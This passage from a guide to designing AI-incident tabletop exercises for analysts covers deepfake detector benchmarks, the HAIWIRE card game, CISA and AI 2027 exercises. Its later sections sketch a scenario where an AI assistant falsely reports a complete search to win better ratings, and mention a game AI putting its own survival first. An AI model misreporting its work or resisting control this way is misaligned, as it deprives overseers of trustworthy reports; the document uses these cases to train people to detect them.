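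A newer problem is that many detectors barely work on recent fakes, whoever appears in them. Researchers often measure this with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen real video. A perfect detector scores 100%, and random guessing scores 50%. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) tested nine detectors on silent five-second clips of people speaking in public, with fakes from seven recent video generators. The detectors had scored between 76% and 94% on an earlier collection of face swaps and talking faces, but scored between 44% and 70% on the new clips.

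Some of those clips imitate official statements, which are probably the closest match to a video that could affect a war. One of the detectors did somewhat better on them, at 72%. But this category has no fakes from commercial generators, because of restrictions on the platform the researchers used. The two detectors with published breakdowns did much worse on commercial fakes than on others.

Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, found much the same with generated videos of wars, disasters and other emergencies. Seven conventional detectors had AUCs between 44% and 57% when averaged across the sources of the fakes. When the researchers simulated the effects of sharing videos on social media, the proportion of fakes caught by another group of detectors, adapted from general AI models, fell from 46% to 1.4%. An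 agency that picks up a video from a messaging app may therefore get a much worse result than the developer got in testing.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), which tested detectors on fakes that circulated in 2024, found that the best commercial detectors clearly outperformed free ones as supplied, but that none reached 90% accuracy. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), which presents its own detection system, cites another benchmark in which simple changes to image quality defeated most free detectors.

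The assumption that the detector catches 90% of fakes therefore looks generous for a new video in a crisis. The assumption that only 20% of videos are fake also looks generous, since an adversary has more reason to plant a fake when an invasion may be near. If half of such videos are fake and the detector catches half of the fakes, a "real" verdict is right only 66% of the time for group A and 62% for group B. The analyst should then write, "A detector found no sign of manipulation, but it misses about half of recent fakes, so this result adds little."

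Under Pagano-Wallace's plan to have people check the video, they would also need to do more than watch it again. Viewers in the study by Shykula and colleagues recognised 76% of the real clips but only 53% of the fakes. They saw only a few seconds of video without sound, whereas an agency's analysts could look for the original file, check where the speaker was that day and see whether other sources reported the speech. An updated version of the exercise should let players request such checks and tell them how long each one takes.

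### Strengths and weaknesses of the design

The exercise makes good use of a limited session. The detector's fault comes from a real test, the roles give players legitimate reasons to disagree, and the invasion forces someone to decide what to do about a technical complaint. An instructor can copy all this with a printed test record, which would work better than running the real FakeFinder because that software needed eight cloud servers and had serious security holes.

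Like any alerted exercise, the session could not show whether players would have noticed the fault on their own. Pagano-Wallace was suspicious partly because of the podcasts she mentions, but also because an earlier course had assigned an article on the dangers of language models and she was inclined to believe the complainant. The group went ahead despite her suspicion. She describes a debate dominated by the risk of staying silent, so the players may have acted because they feared missing an invasion, not because they trusted FakeFinder. Acting on that fear would be a different mistake from trusting a faulty detector, and it may not have been a mistake at all.

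The adviser's rebuke makes it harder to see that a reasonable decision can turn out badly. When a team reports a video as 70% likely to be real, the video will be fake three times in ten, even if the team judged it well and stated its uncertainty clearly. Withholding the same video would usually suppress a genuine warning. Brennan and colleagues do not explain whether a different choice would have changed the ending, or how clearly the group's final report expressed its doubts. An instructor should judge the wording of the report before revealing whether the video was real, because an officer who hears only the rebuke may learn to withhold anything that came from a machine.

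The tool's fault must also give players a reason to doubt the particular verdict it returns. The audit's best-known finding is about false alarms, which are a reason to doubt a "fake" verdict but hardly a "real" one. In the same data, the NTech model missed fakes with East Asian faces less than half as often as fakes with White faces. If a designer copied those figures and had FakeFinder label a video of an East Asian speaker "real", the figures would give a careful player no extra reason to doubt the verdict. If players are meant to doubt a "real" verdict, the test record should show that the detector misses many fakes of the relevant kind.

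Some of the group's difficulty came from questions that an agency can settle in advance. In *An "ethical matrix" for FakeFinder*, Brennen and Ashley recommend setting a minimum confidence that a prediction must reach before anyone may act on it. Brennen adds in slides that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks, so every system needs a short-term containment plan for the meantime. An instructor can give the team such a plan and see whether they follow it, or leave it out and let them discover that they need one. Leaving it out suits a class of future leaders, who may one day have to write the plan. Working analysts would probably gain more from practising with one.

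The only published evidence that anyone learned from the exercise is the two students' reflections, with no measurement of what players could do before and after it.

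## Writing the incident, running the session and debriefing

IQT built Deepfake Incident Response on its own audit of a detector. Instructors without an audit can start from a failure someone else has documented, as IQT did for *HAIWIRE*, its card game about AI incidents. The game has 20 incident cards and 40 inject cards. Its incidents come from the AI Incident Database and include a driverless car that kills a pedestrian, a chess robot that fractures a child's finger, and a navigation app that sends drivers towards a wildfire. The rules link to the original files in IQT Labs' hAIwire repository on GitHub, and copies of the cards and rules are also available elsewhere online.

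### Turning a documented failure into an incident

In HAIWIRE, players run the company behind the faulty system. Analysts have usually used somebody else's tool and passed on its results, so a designer who adapts a case for them should keep the cause of the failure and change the setting.

On one card, a company's top engineer reports that its facial recognition software leads to wrongful arrests in the great majority of cases. In an invented version for analysts, an agency's face-matching tool identifies a man photographed at a border meeting as a known arms dealer. An analyst reports the identification, and an allied intelligence service detains the man. His lawyer then sends hospital records that place him 900 kilometres away on the day of the meeting.

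Before writing anything for the players, the designer should settle what really happened. Suppose the match is wrong because the photographer took the picture at dusk and from the side, and the tool performs badly on such pictures. Nobody has tampered with the tool. The designer then decides when players can learn each fact. Players start with the match score, the analyst's report and the lawyer's letter. If they ask for the tool's test record or the original photograph, they receive it with the next inject. They never find out how the developers trained the tool. The designer needs to give a reason for this within the story, or players will assume the moderator is being difficult. One realistic reason, used in a HAIWIRE inject, is that two suppliers invoke a non-disclosure agreement covering the technology.

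RAND also releases information in steps. In its Robot Insurgency scenario, which it ran four times with different participants, players first advise the president on a massive cyberattack that the government is struggling to attribute. The second turn is set about a week later. Players therefore have to commit to a response before they know the cause, as teams dealing with a faulty AI tool often do.

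A scenario can have too many complications. The simulation in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* opened with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory. The organisers then added signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure, and hints that China might have built AGI. That may suit officials practising for a national crisis, but in a class about one tool, each of those developments would reasonably draw players' attention away from the tool.

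The players may also disagree about whether the event counts as an AI incident. Brennen defines one as an event in which an AI system's undesirable or unexpected behaviour causes actual or potential harm to people or property. A wrong match that gets a man jailed clearly qualifies. But if the tool correctly reported a weak match and the analyst wrote it up as a firm identification, the system worked as it should and the fault was the analyst's overreliance. A designer who wants to teach players about overreliance should expect this argument and leave time for it.

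### Injects that force a new decision

For each inject, the designer should write down what the players will probably have decided by then and why the new information makes that decision inadequate. If the team could give the same answer before and after the inject, it only adds background detail.

In the face-matching story, the team will probably start by asking the engineers what went wrong. But under a HAIWIRE card called "Diagnosis overruns", the best engineers "cannot determine the root cause of this incident" and want more time and money. The team must then decide whether analysts may keep using a tool whose failure nobody can explain. Real investigators may never isolate one defect either. Microsoft warns that an AI system's bad behaviour can emerge from a mixture of training data, later adjustments, the user's context and retrieved material.

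Suppose the team suspends the tool and asks for a list of other identifications that analysts took from it. On the card "Logs? Timber!", most of the log entries from around the incident are missing. The team has to choose between warning readers about every report that might have used the tool and only those it can trace. The first choice casts doubt on a lot of sound work, while the second may leave another innocent man in detention.

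An outside analysis can also cast doubt on a decision. In HAIWIRE, a partner organisation publishes a study showing that the players' company was more at fault than anyone had realised. Here, the ally could run the photograph through its own software and get no match. The team must then decide whether to withdraw the identification, but it should first ask whether the ally's software is any better on photographs taken from the side.

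A demand from a superior fits best at the end, when the team has the most information to summarize. The director is about to brief a minister and wants one sentence on whether the man is the arms dealer. *True Teamwork* (Straight, 2025) uses a similar inject for schools, in which a television station calls about a cyberattack and the principal needs talking points in two minutes. One question for the team is what to say when you don't know everything yet, which is a good question because it doesn't suggest an answer.

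HAIWIRE's injects often fail this test, because players draw them at random. The card "This incident has resulted in accidental loss of a human life" can follow a copyright dispute over an AI-made recording of Frank Sinatra singing Britney Spears. Roughly half of the injects concern money, staff or reputation, including one in which the data scientists are on strike "until they get better cold brew in the lab". Such cards can keep a group of strangers talking, but they give players little reason to change what they do with the software. The deck also has no card that requires players to correct an assessment a decision-maker has already read, a gap that matters for analysts. In the closest card, the company must restate three years of accounts.

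An instructor can fix much of this by choosing the cards beforehand. The rules let the dealer replace any card that might distress a player. Red marks incidents that involve serious injury or death, but a card about an anti-shoplifting algorithm mentions extra deaths from COVID-19 and isn't red. The dealer should therefore read the whole deck first.

For a single incident, it is better to write two versions of an inject and use the one that follows from the team's choice. If the team suspends the face-matching tool, the next message could report a backlog of 300 photographs, one of which may show a wanted man now boarding a flight. If the team keeps the tool running, the next message could come from a second detainee's lawyer. Players then see that both choices have drawbacks. Software like the system in *Snow Globe* can generate injects from players' decisions, but a designer who writes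 the pair in advance can check it for mistakes.

### What HAIWIRE's dice teach

In a round of HAIWIRE, the group discusses an incident for about two minutes and then draws two to four injects, with more for graver incidents. It discusses each inject for another two minutes and then rolls a ten-sided die. On a 1 to 7, the response fails and the inject "persists". On an 8 or 9, the response partly succeeds and the group discards the inject. A 10 is a complete success and ends the incident.

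The players' proposals don't affect the roll. Each extra inject also gives them another chance to roll a 10, so the most serious incidents are the most likely to end in complete success. With *n* injects, the chance of at least one 10 is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. Four of the inject cards end an incident without any roll, which raises the chances further. IQT Labs also allows groups to use a six-sided die instead of a ten-sided one. A 6 then counts as a complete success, which raises the chance on each roll from 1 in 10 to 1 in 6.

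| Chance that the incident ends in complete success | 2 injects | 3 injects | 4 injects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-sided die, ignoring the four ending cards | 19% | 27% | 34% |
| Ten-sided die, full deck freshly shuffled | 35% | 47% | 58% |
| Six-sided die, ignoring the four ending cards | 31% | 42% | 52% |
| Revised rule below, poor responses | 9% | 3% | 1% |
| Revised rule below, good responses | 49% | 34% | 24% |

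Few players will notice the pattern, because an incident takes 12 to 15 minutes and a group may play only three. They are more likely to notice good plans failing. A team that suspends the tool, warns its users and saves the evidence has the same 70% chance of failure on each roll as a team that does nothing. A class that plays by this rule therefore gets no feedback on the quality of its decisions, although luck matters in real incidents too and the dice may be there mainly to keep the game moving.

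The ending cards are worse. On one, the data scientists patch the system so that "this never happens again". On another, a judge dismisses all claims because third-party software was at fault, although that software could go on harming people. On a third, a new model's bias cancels out an old model's bias, but the combined system can still be wrong about a particular person even if its errors balance on average. An instructor should remove these cards or have the group explain what could still go wrong.

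IQT's longer rules contain a partial remedy. They make the roll optional and, in groups of five or more, let one player act as the "Conscience of the Community", who considers how well the group addressed, mitigated and prevented harm. A class should use this role even if it keeps the dice, because it is the only part of the game in which anyone judges the response.

A designer can also use dice to reward good work. Antisyphon Training, one of the firms behind the cybersecurity card game Backdoors & Breaches, describes a forerunner in which players rolled a 20-sided die for every action and added 3 if their team had procedures for it. That bonus raises the chance of success by 15 percentage points on most rolls. A designer should borrow it but test it first, because the makers say they ran into a serious problem with the game when other people tried it.

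A version for HAIWIRE could add 1 to the roll for each of four things in the team's response:

- It names the person who decides.
- It settles what happens to the tool and what people will use instead.
- It preserves the evidence.
- It warns those who relied on the tool's output.

A total of 8 or more clears the inject, and the incident ends well only if the team clears every inject. The chance of clearing an inject rises from 30% for a response with none of the four to 70% for a response with all four. The last two rows of the table use these figures, with the ending cards removed. Grave incidents become the hardest to resolve, and the team's response makes a large difference.

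Reading out the four points beforehand would tell players what to do, so the moderator should explain the scoring after the first incident. Before each later roll, the moderator can announce the odds the team has earned. If a plan with a 70% chance of success then fails, players can see that it was still a good plan. A moderator's judgement is better than a die roll for a single, carefully written incident, because four points cannot cover every sensible response.

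### CISA's exercises and Backdoors & Breaches

Some other AI incident exercises focus on attackers. In June 2024, more than 50 AI specialists from companies, the US government and foreign governments spent four hours on a simulated cyberattack involving an AI system, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). CISA ran the exercise at Microsoft's offices in Virginia. Washington Technology's *CISA conducts AI-driven cyber tabletop exercise with government and industry* (2024) lists participants including large companies such as Amazon Web Services and IBM, and AI security specialists such as HiddenLayer and Protect AI.

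Scale AI, which supplies training data, hosted the second exercise. Participants included operators of critical infrastructure who were adding AI to their systems. CISA puts total attendance at about 150, so the second exercise was probably larger.

Axios reported that CISA did not disclose the simulated incident, but CISA has since posted the first exercise's scenario on its website. The main publication from the series is the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, which explains how companies can voluntarily share information about AI incidents and what CISA may do with it. CISA does not seem to have published an after-action report for either AI exercise, as it did in 2024 for a different exercise, *Cyber Storm IX*. A CISA official told Axios that the first session helped the agency work out whom to call at each company in an AI incident. That is useful to CISA, but outsiders cannot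 learn from it how well the participants responded. An instructor can still borrow the problem of deciding who must tell whom, and how soon, once a supplier suspects that someone has tampered with its model.

Backdoors & Breaches is much easier to copy. In Black Hills Information Security's *The Original Incident Response Card Game*, a player called the Incident Captain builds a scenario from hidden attack cards. The other players work together to uncover what happened, using dice and cards that represent ways of detecting an attack. The core deck has 52 cards.

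The AI Incident Response & Control Project, a group that makes free security materials, has produced an AI expansion. *Learn practical skills TODAY to prepare for AI Incident Response* (Soward, 2025) describes a workshop that used it at a free-software conference in November 2025. The workshop was open to people with no experience of AI or incident response. It offered four kinds of incident: compromised research and development, a serious breach through an AI system, defacement or manipulation of an AI system, and exploitation of one. Each session had a 10-minute briefing, 30 to 60 minutes of play, and about 20 minutes for a debrief and an exit survey. The survey results do not appear to be public.

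The hidden cards are this game's main advantage over HAIWIRE. Because the captain sets the cause before play, a good question gets players closer to the truth. An instructor could replace most of the hidden attacks with causes of malfunction, such as unrepresentative training data, drift, or a user who misread a score. One attack should stay in the deck so that players cannot rule it out. Players could then spend their turns on checks such as running the tool on photographs of known people, comparing this month's results with last year's, or reading the access log. This mix would suit analysts better than a deck of attacks alone, since IQT found an attacker in only about one incident in twenty.

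### A plan for 90 minutes

This plan uses the face-matching incident, three injects and a team of five to seven people. It is an alerted exercise because players learn at the start about the complaint against the tool.

| Minutes | What the players do | What the moderator does |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Read their roles and the rules | Explains that the incident is fictional and that nobody will grade the decisions |
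| 10–20 | Read the incident report, then privately write down how likely the match is to be right, how confident they are, and what to do with the tool | Answers questions of fact only, and collects the answers |
| 20–32 | Respond to the engineers' failure to find a cause | Makes sure that the team decides whether to suspend the tool |
| 32–44 | Respond to the ally's analysis, or to the missing logs | Delivers the version that follows from the last decision, with any document the team asked for |
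| 44–56 | Write the director's sentence for the minister | Enforces the deadline and reads the sentence aloud |
| 56–62 | Privately repeat the estimates from the start | Marks where people changed their minds |
| 62–87 | Debrief | Reveals the true cause about halfway through |
| 87–90 | Write down one thing to change in their own work | Keeps a copy, to ask about a month later |

Each 12-minute block leaves about eight minutes for discussion once players have read the inject, recorded their decision and heard its consequence. With all seven roles from Deepfake Incident Response, each player gets little more than a minute. If time runs short, the moderator should drop an inject and keep the debrief.

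Moderators often steer players towards one answer without meaning to. Asking "Wouldn't it be safer to suspend the tool?" reveals the moderator's opinion, while "What will analysts use tomorrow if you suspend it, and what could go wrong if you don't?" leaves the decision open. Straight, in *AI-Assisted Incident Response*, lists what students should discover and tells teachers to let them find it for themselves. That is good advice, but a moderator with such a list can still steer by nodding at the answers on it and questioning the rest. Asking the same follow-up question after every answer helps.

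Another common fault is letting the technical expert settle everything. Once a data scientist says a tool is sound, a communications officer is unlikely to argue. The moderator can call on the expert last and ask what the expert doesn't know about the tool. The designer can also give another role a fact the expert lacks. For example, the liaison officer might know that the ally has a clearer photograph.

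Discussions of AI failures also tend to stop at blame. It may be true that the analyst should have checked, but the next analyst will have the same tool, deadline and score on the screen. When players name a culprit, the moderator can ask what that person knew at the time and what would have caught the error before the report went out. If players start arguing about blame while the ally is still holding the man, the moderator should note it for the debrief and return the team to the decision.

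### Running the debrief

Debriefs appear to work quite well in other kinds of training. In a 2013 meta-analysis, *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, Tannenbaum and Cerasoli combined 46 samples covering 2,136 individuals and teams. Those who debriefed did better than comparison groups by an average of 0.67 standard deviations, or 0.54 without three extreme results.

The authors describe the overall effect as a 25% improvement. All their percentages match the gain in rank that an effect of that size implies, so the 25% means that an average participant would move from the middle of the comparison group to above about 75% of it, not that participants would make 25% fewer mistakes. Many of the studies did not assign people at random, and most of the samples came from medicine. None of these results shows that a debrief makes analysts better at judging AI output.

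Tannenbaum and Cerasoli counted a session as a debrief only if it met four conditions. Participants had to work out lessons for themselves, so a lecture from the moderator on what the team got wrong would not have qualified. The purpose had to be learning rather than appraisal. The discussion had to cover specific events and draw on more than one source of information.

The evidence on how to run a debrief is weaker. Sessions with a facilitator had an average effect of 0.75, against 0.25 for those without, but only two samples lacked a facilitator, and removing the extreme results cuts the 0.75 to 0.53. Highly structured debriefs also seemed better than moderately structured ones, at 0.69 against 0.54, but the same adjustment cuts the 0.69 to 0.56. The average debrief took about 18 minutes, and longer ones did not have noticeably larger effects. The plan above allows 25 minutes so that there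 is time to explain the tool's hidden fault, but an instructor can use a few of those minutes for play if needed.

Later work complicates the case for a facilitator. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)*, Keiser and Arthur (2021) combined 61 studies and found an average effect of 0.79, though they measured a wider range of outcomes than task performance. Participant-led debriefs worked best when they focused on the team or used an objective record of what had happened. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli had found almost no benefit from video and similar aids, but Keiser and Arthur found that objective records consistently helped. They also found that highly structured debriefs worked better in the military, while structure made little difference in healthcare.

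A fixed list of questions and a written record therefore seem sensible for a military class. The private estimates and the sentence for the minister provide the record. A moderator is still useful in an exercise about a faulty tool, because somebody has to explain the fault.

The US Army's after-action review offers a simple structure. As the Chartered College of Teaching's *Research-informed practice* describes it, a group asks what it set out to do, what actually happened, why, and what it will do next time. Those questions are too general to bring out much about an AI tool, so the moderator should add some that refer to the incident:

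- What did you take the match score to mean when you first read it?
- Which words in the sentence for the minister rest on the tool alone?
- What made you change your estimate, and was it evidence or somebody's rank?
- What did you know that you did not tell the team?
- If the match had been right, which of your decisions would you regret?
- Which tool in your own work gives you a number that you have never checked?

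The team should answer the first four questions before the moderator reveals that the match was wrong. Once people know it was wrong, they tend to remember having doubted it all along, and their written estimates help check that memory. The question about a correct match belongs after the reveal and is meant to keep the class from concluding that it should ignore face-matching tools.

IQT's guidebook on AI incidents provides material for the last part of the debrief. Brennen's slides list nine topics that an organisation's policy should address, and each can become a question about the session.

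| Policy topic | Question for the team |
|---|---|
| Who takes part in the response | Whose knowledge did you need and not have? |
| Who makes decisions during an incident | Did everyone know who could suspend the tool? |
| Triage, or deciding what is urgent | Would you have acted on this complaint if nobody had been in custody? |
| Procedures for reproducing and verifying an incident | Did anyone run the photograph through the tool again? |
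| Surveillance or interdiction, meaning whether to watch a problem or stop it | If you had suspected an attacker, would you have left the tool running to learn more? |
| Chain of custody for affected systems and data | Who saved the photograph, the logs and a copy of the tool? |
| Communication during and after the incident | When did the ally hear about your doubts? |
| Who is accountable for the response | Who would have to explain to the minister how you handled this? |
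| Who revises the policies over time | Who will change the procedure after today? |

Nine questions are too many for the time available. The moderator should pick the two or three that caused trouble during play and leave the team with the full list.

The team could also draft the short-term containment plan that Brennen wants every AI system to have before deployment. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, suggests dealing with the immediate damage first, then stopping or pausing the system, using a temporary alternative if there is one, and starting to keep records.

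A first draft for the face-matching tool could be four sentences long. "If the tool may have misidentified someone in custody, the duty officer tells the detaining service at once. The duty officer may suspend the tool after a single credible complaint. While it is suspended, two analysts compare faces independently, starting with people in custody. The technical team saves the photographs, the logs and a copy of the software before anyone tries to repair the tool."

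## Adding deception by an adversary or by the AI itself

In the face-matching incident, nobody is trying to deceive the analysts, so no one tampers with the checks they ask for. But an adversary who plants a fake video can also plant posts that seem to confirm it, and a deceptive AI assistant can give false answers about its own work. Designers should put these two kinds of deception in separate sessions because they call for different checks. Analysts expose a fake video by tracing its origin and looking at what independent sources report, and a deceptive assistant by comparing its account of its work with records it could not alter.

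Players get confused when the designer doesn't specify the kind of deception. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* describes a test of The Endgame, a wargame about the future of AI for about 40 people, in which three players formed a team called "The AI". Some testers could not tell whether this team represented a superintelligent machine or people misusing powerful models. The game designer who wrote the notes would assign the human hackers to another team next time.

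### Fake media beside accurate reporting

The most dramatic account of an exercise with fabricated media comes from Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detectors. In late 2025, two NATO bodies, Allied Command Transformation and the NATO Communications and Information Agency, studied how AI-made content affects the planning of military operations. Rauschenbach writes in *Reality Defender Joins NATO’s Cognitive Warfare Experimentation* that the company designed deepfakes for the experiment. Experienced planners had trustworthy analytical tools and data, but also hostile AI tools and the deepfakes. According to Rauschenbach, they repeatedly ignored detailed, verified reports that indicated no imminent threat in favour of a single fake news video, and at one point ordered military action because of it.

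This is a vendor's claim, and it is hard to judge because the account does not give the number of planners, how many of them the video fooled, or the results of any group that worked without the video. Planners in an exercise may also expect trouble, since organisers seldom gather experienced officers for a scenario without a threat. The hostile AI tools could also have contributed to the result.

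Rauschenbach concludes that armed forces need automated detection at every level of command, but does not describe any planners who had a detector and did better. The planners in this case already had good evidence against the video. Many detectors classify recent fakes as real, and that error could have made the planners' decision worse.

An instructor can still borrow the set-up, which needs only a folder of reports, one video and a deadline. The exercise also needs a second version in which the video is genuine, so that players cannot succeed by distrusting every video. Suppose the video shows tanks crossing a border bridge at dawn. In the fake version, a patrol photographed the same bridge an hour after dawn and found no sign of tanks. In the genuine version, the reports of a quiet border are accurate but date from the previous evening. Players can tell the versions apart by checking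 when each report was collected, without analysing the video for signs of fakery.

Someone should play the adversary, who needs one false belief to plant, some knowledge of what the analysts already expect, and a small supply of material, such as the video and two social media accounts that repost it. Players learn from the reposts to ask whether sources are independent. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that an attack is under way, and that such a video is four times as likely to appear during an attack as otherwise. The video should raise her estimate to about 31%. If she counts the two reposts as separate evidence of the same strength, her estimate rises to 88%, although she has seen only one video.

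A second role-player can act as the office that collects information and, after a realistic delay, answer requests for the original upload or the speaker's whereabouts. The leader in the video should be fictional so that a leaked copy cannot be mistaken for a real statement.

Software can also play the adversary. *Playing the Adversary* (2026), from the National Security Institute at George Mason University, describes an Arctic wargame in which NATO faced an AI-powered opponent over five turns, representing about 24 hours. One move made the NATO side work out whether a platform was civilian infrastructure, a commercial project or a military encroachment. An adversary can therefore test analysts with something real but ambiguous, without forging any media. The organisers gave both the AI and the human players incomplete information, and assessed whether the AI's behaviour fitted recognisable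 patterns of Russian practice. Instructors who use software this way need a similar check, because players may otherwise learn patterns specific to the software and mistake them for the adversary's.

### The Malaysian exercise

After deciding that a video is fake, analysts still have to decide what to do about it. *Tabletop exercise on cyber crisis with Malaysia’s security sector*, from the policy institute ISIS Malaysia (Institute of Strategic and International Studies), describes an exercise on the response, which the institute organised with the US embassy. Policymakers, security agencies, regulators and business representatives faced a four-week campaign of cyberattacks and disinformation during a politically sensitive period. They advised ministers and agencies through three successive phases: a disinformation offensive, cyberattacks that disrupted physical systems, and a national crisis.

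ISIS Malaysia found that players responded well within their own jurisdictions but seldom worked across agencies, even though facilitators had told them that coordination was welcome. Players reacted to each event and were unsure what to do after an investigation, including whether its results should go through the Attorney General's office before Malaysia publicly blamed anyone. The organisers suggest that false stories and cyberattacks can spread within hours, while agencies take days or weeks to coordinate.

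The lack of coordination may mean that the agencies have no working relationships, but the organisers acknowledge that players may have wanted to stay in their roles. A designer could distinguish between these explanations by giving two agencies halves of the same clue and each other's phone numbers. If they still do not talk, staying in role is a less likely reason.

The opening speech mentioned deepfakes, but the findings do not cover whether players could recognise one. The organisers' criticism of their own design is more useful for teaching analysts about deception. Players started investigations in the first phase and abandoned them in the second because the next situation report did not address them. In a lesson about fake media, that would ruin the exercise by teaching players that checking is pointless. The designer should have answers ready for the likeliest investigations, even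 if one answer is only "the platform will reply tomorrow". Players also became absorbed only in the latter half of the second phase, and ISIS Malaysia recommends a full day next time. In a 90-minute class, it would be better to run only one phase.

### Intelligence Rising and the AI Futures exercise

Two long-running role-plays deal with AI systems that may not do what their makers want. Intelligence Rising grew out of free-form games that Avin and colleagues ran. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version in which two teams play governments and two play technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses two policy actions and divides up its AI research effort without knowing the others' choices. The facilitator then resolves all the choices together, handling privately any that a team wants to keep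 secret.

None of the four teams plays the AI. The facilitator decides how safe an advanced system turns out to be, and facilitators did this in slightly different ways. Three of the facilitators ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, usually with 8 to 12 players, for groups that included AI companies, insurers, think tanks and university courses. At least 39 of the games included players who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

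The facilitators report that in most games, companies advanced faster than governments could plan for, and government policies were generally reactive. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) also quotes the developers' warning that companies in the game stress safety to governments but often give it low priority internally. An analyst could encounter this kind of supplier deception in a vendor's assurances about a tool.

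The AI Futures Project, the group behind the forecast AI 2027, built an exercise in which someone plays the AI. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, lists the other roles for one session as the US government, a leading AI company's managers and safety team, China, and the press and public. The facilitator, called "Reality", plays the rest of the world and rolls dice when the outcome of a contested action is uncertain. Each turn takes about 30 minutes and covers one to three months of the story, and the session lasts three to four hours.

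The AI Futures Project reports more than 30 runs of the exercise, with players including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. It says the exercise has helped its own thinking and that of many participants, but this is the organisers' opinion, not a measured result.

In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing the AI in a group of about a dozen. A dice roll at the start determined the AI's values. His character was not evil, but it would put its own survival ahead of doing right by humanity if it had to choose. Adler warns that a real superintelligence could probably devise better plans than any of his.

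These exercises, like the simulated crises that RAND and the Institute for Security and Technology run, are mostly about strategy and policy. An analyst might leave any of them with firmer opinions about an AI race but no practice in checking a report. Few published exercises seem to have analysts work with a deceptive AI. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a CIA and IQT project that is closer to an analyst's work, but the project studies collaboration between people and conversational AI.

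*AGIxAnimals Wargame* shows that rewriting an existing exercise is feasible. Its organisers first ran the AI Futures exercise unchanged to learn how it worked, then ran it with a new scenario about animal welfare, and then made further changes. Their final version had four rounds in three hours. An intelligence school could follow the same steps, although it would have to replace nearly all the roles.

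### A deceptive assistant on the analyst's desk

A smaller exercise could use the assistant that reports a complete search after stopping halfway. Suppose that an analyst asks it to find every mention of a port closure in 40 diplomatic cables. The assistant reports that it has searched all 40 and found three relevant ones. The designer prepares three versions of what really happened:

- **Sound:** The assistant searched everything, and there are only three relevant cables.
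- **Malfunction:** It searched everything but missed four cables that use the port's old name.
- **Deception:** It opened only the first 20 and hid this because users give better ratings to complete searches. Four relevant cables are among the other 20.

The table shows what players learn from each check.

| Check | Sound | Malfunction | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the three cited cables | They support the report | They support the report | They support the report |
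| Ask the assistant whether it searched everything | "Yes" | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Open ten other cables at random | Nothing relevant | 73% chance of finding a missed cable | 73% chance of finding a missed cable |
| Read the archive's access log | 40 cables opened | 40 cables opened | 20 cables opened |
| Read the assistant's working notes | Search finished | Search finished | 20 cables left, report as complete |

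Many analysts would probably start with the first two checks, but neither distinguishes the versions. Opening cables at random works better, though an analyst who opens five instead of ten has only a 46% chance of finding a missed one. An analyst who opens the first ten cables in the archive will find nothing wrong in the deception version, because the assistant did search those. An analyst can tell the versions apart in a minute by reading the access log, provided that the archive's own server keeps it and the assistant cannot edit it.

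The log does not prove deception, since a counting error could also make the assistant report 40 cables after opening 20. The working notes remove that doubt in the exercise, but real notes may be missing or misleading, so players should not learn to depend on them. Players can withdraw the report based on the log alone.

What the office does next depends on the cause. If it was a counting error, the developers can repair the counter and analysts can read the remaining cables. After deception, the office has very little reason to trust the assistant's own explanation, and someone must compare its earlier reports of complete searches with the logs.

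The moderator can choose the version at random before the session, as dice set the AI's values in Adler's game. The moderator can also limit players to two checks at a time, adapting the limit of two actions per turn in Intelligence Rising. Players write down their checks while the person playing the assistant writes the next message, and the moderator then reveals both. This keeps the assistant's player from adjusting a lie to checks that a real system would not know about.

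### Who plays the assistant and what players can discover

Whoever plays the assistant needs a private briefing. Avin and colleagues tried meeting each player for 15 to 30 minutes before some of their games, which would be enough time here. The briefing should cover what the assistant did, what earns it good ratings, what it may lie about, and which records it cannot alter. The player should type from another room so that the other players can't see them hesitate or smile.

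The weakness that Adler describes matters much less at this scale, because a player can maintain one false claim about 20 cables without imitating a superintelligence. Overacting is a bigger risk. A player who has just learned that they are playing a deceptive AI may try something extreme, such as seizing the building. Avin and colleagues suggest that about one action in ten should be something the player thinks has only a 10% chance of happening, so a player who sends ten messages would make about one of them far-fetched.

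A language model instructed to deceive can play the assistant for several groups at once, but it may reveal the deception when a player asks directly, or make a second false claim that contradicts the log. The designer should test it with the most direct questions possible. During play, the moderator can read each reply before it reaches the players and keep a record for the debrief, as NSI did with the outputs of its human and AI players. In the debrief, the moderator should tell players that the model was instructed to deceive, or they may think that the office's own assistant deceives people unprompted.

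As in the face-matching incident, the designer should settle the facts beforehand, and a fact sheet helps. Every lie needs at least one trace that players can find in the time available. If players request a check that nobody planned, the moderator works out the answer from the sheet. A commenter on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, who had also taken part in an AI Futures wargame, complained that the game master in both formats had time only for quick improvised rulings. *Intelligence Rising*, from CSER, the Cambridge research centre where Avin works, reports that writing down more of the game's rules made sessions more consistent and reduced the expertise needed to run them.

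*Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* recommends keeping the AI's capabilities private, which makes sense in a game about being overtaken by a superintelligence. Analysts normally know what their software can do and which archives it can open, so hiding this would make the exercise less realistic. The exercise should instead hide what the assistant did this time. If nobody has asked for the log by the halfway point, a colleague can mention a relevant cable that the report omitted. In the version where the assistant's work is sound, the colleague can mention a cable that turns out to concern another port.

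### Using the agent incidents of 2026

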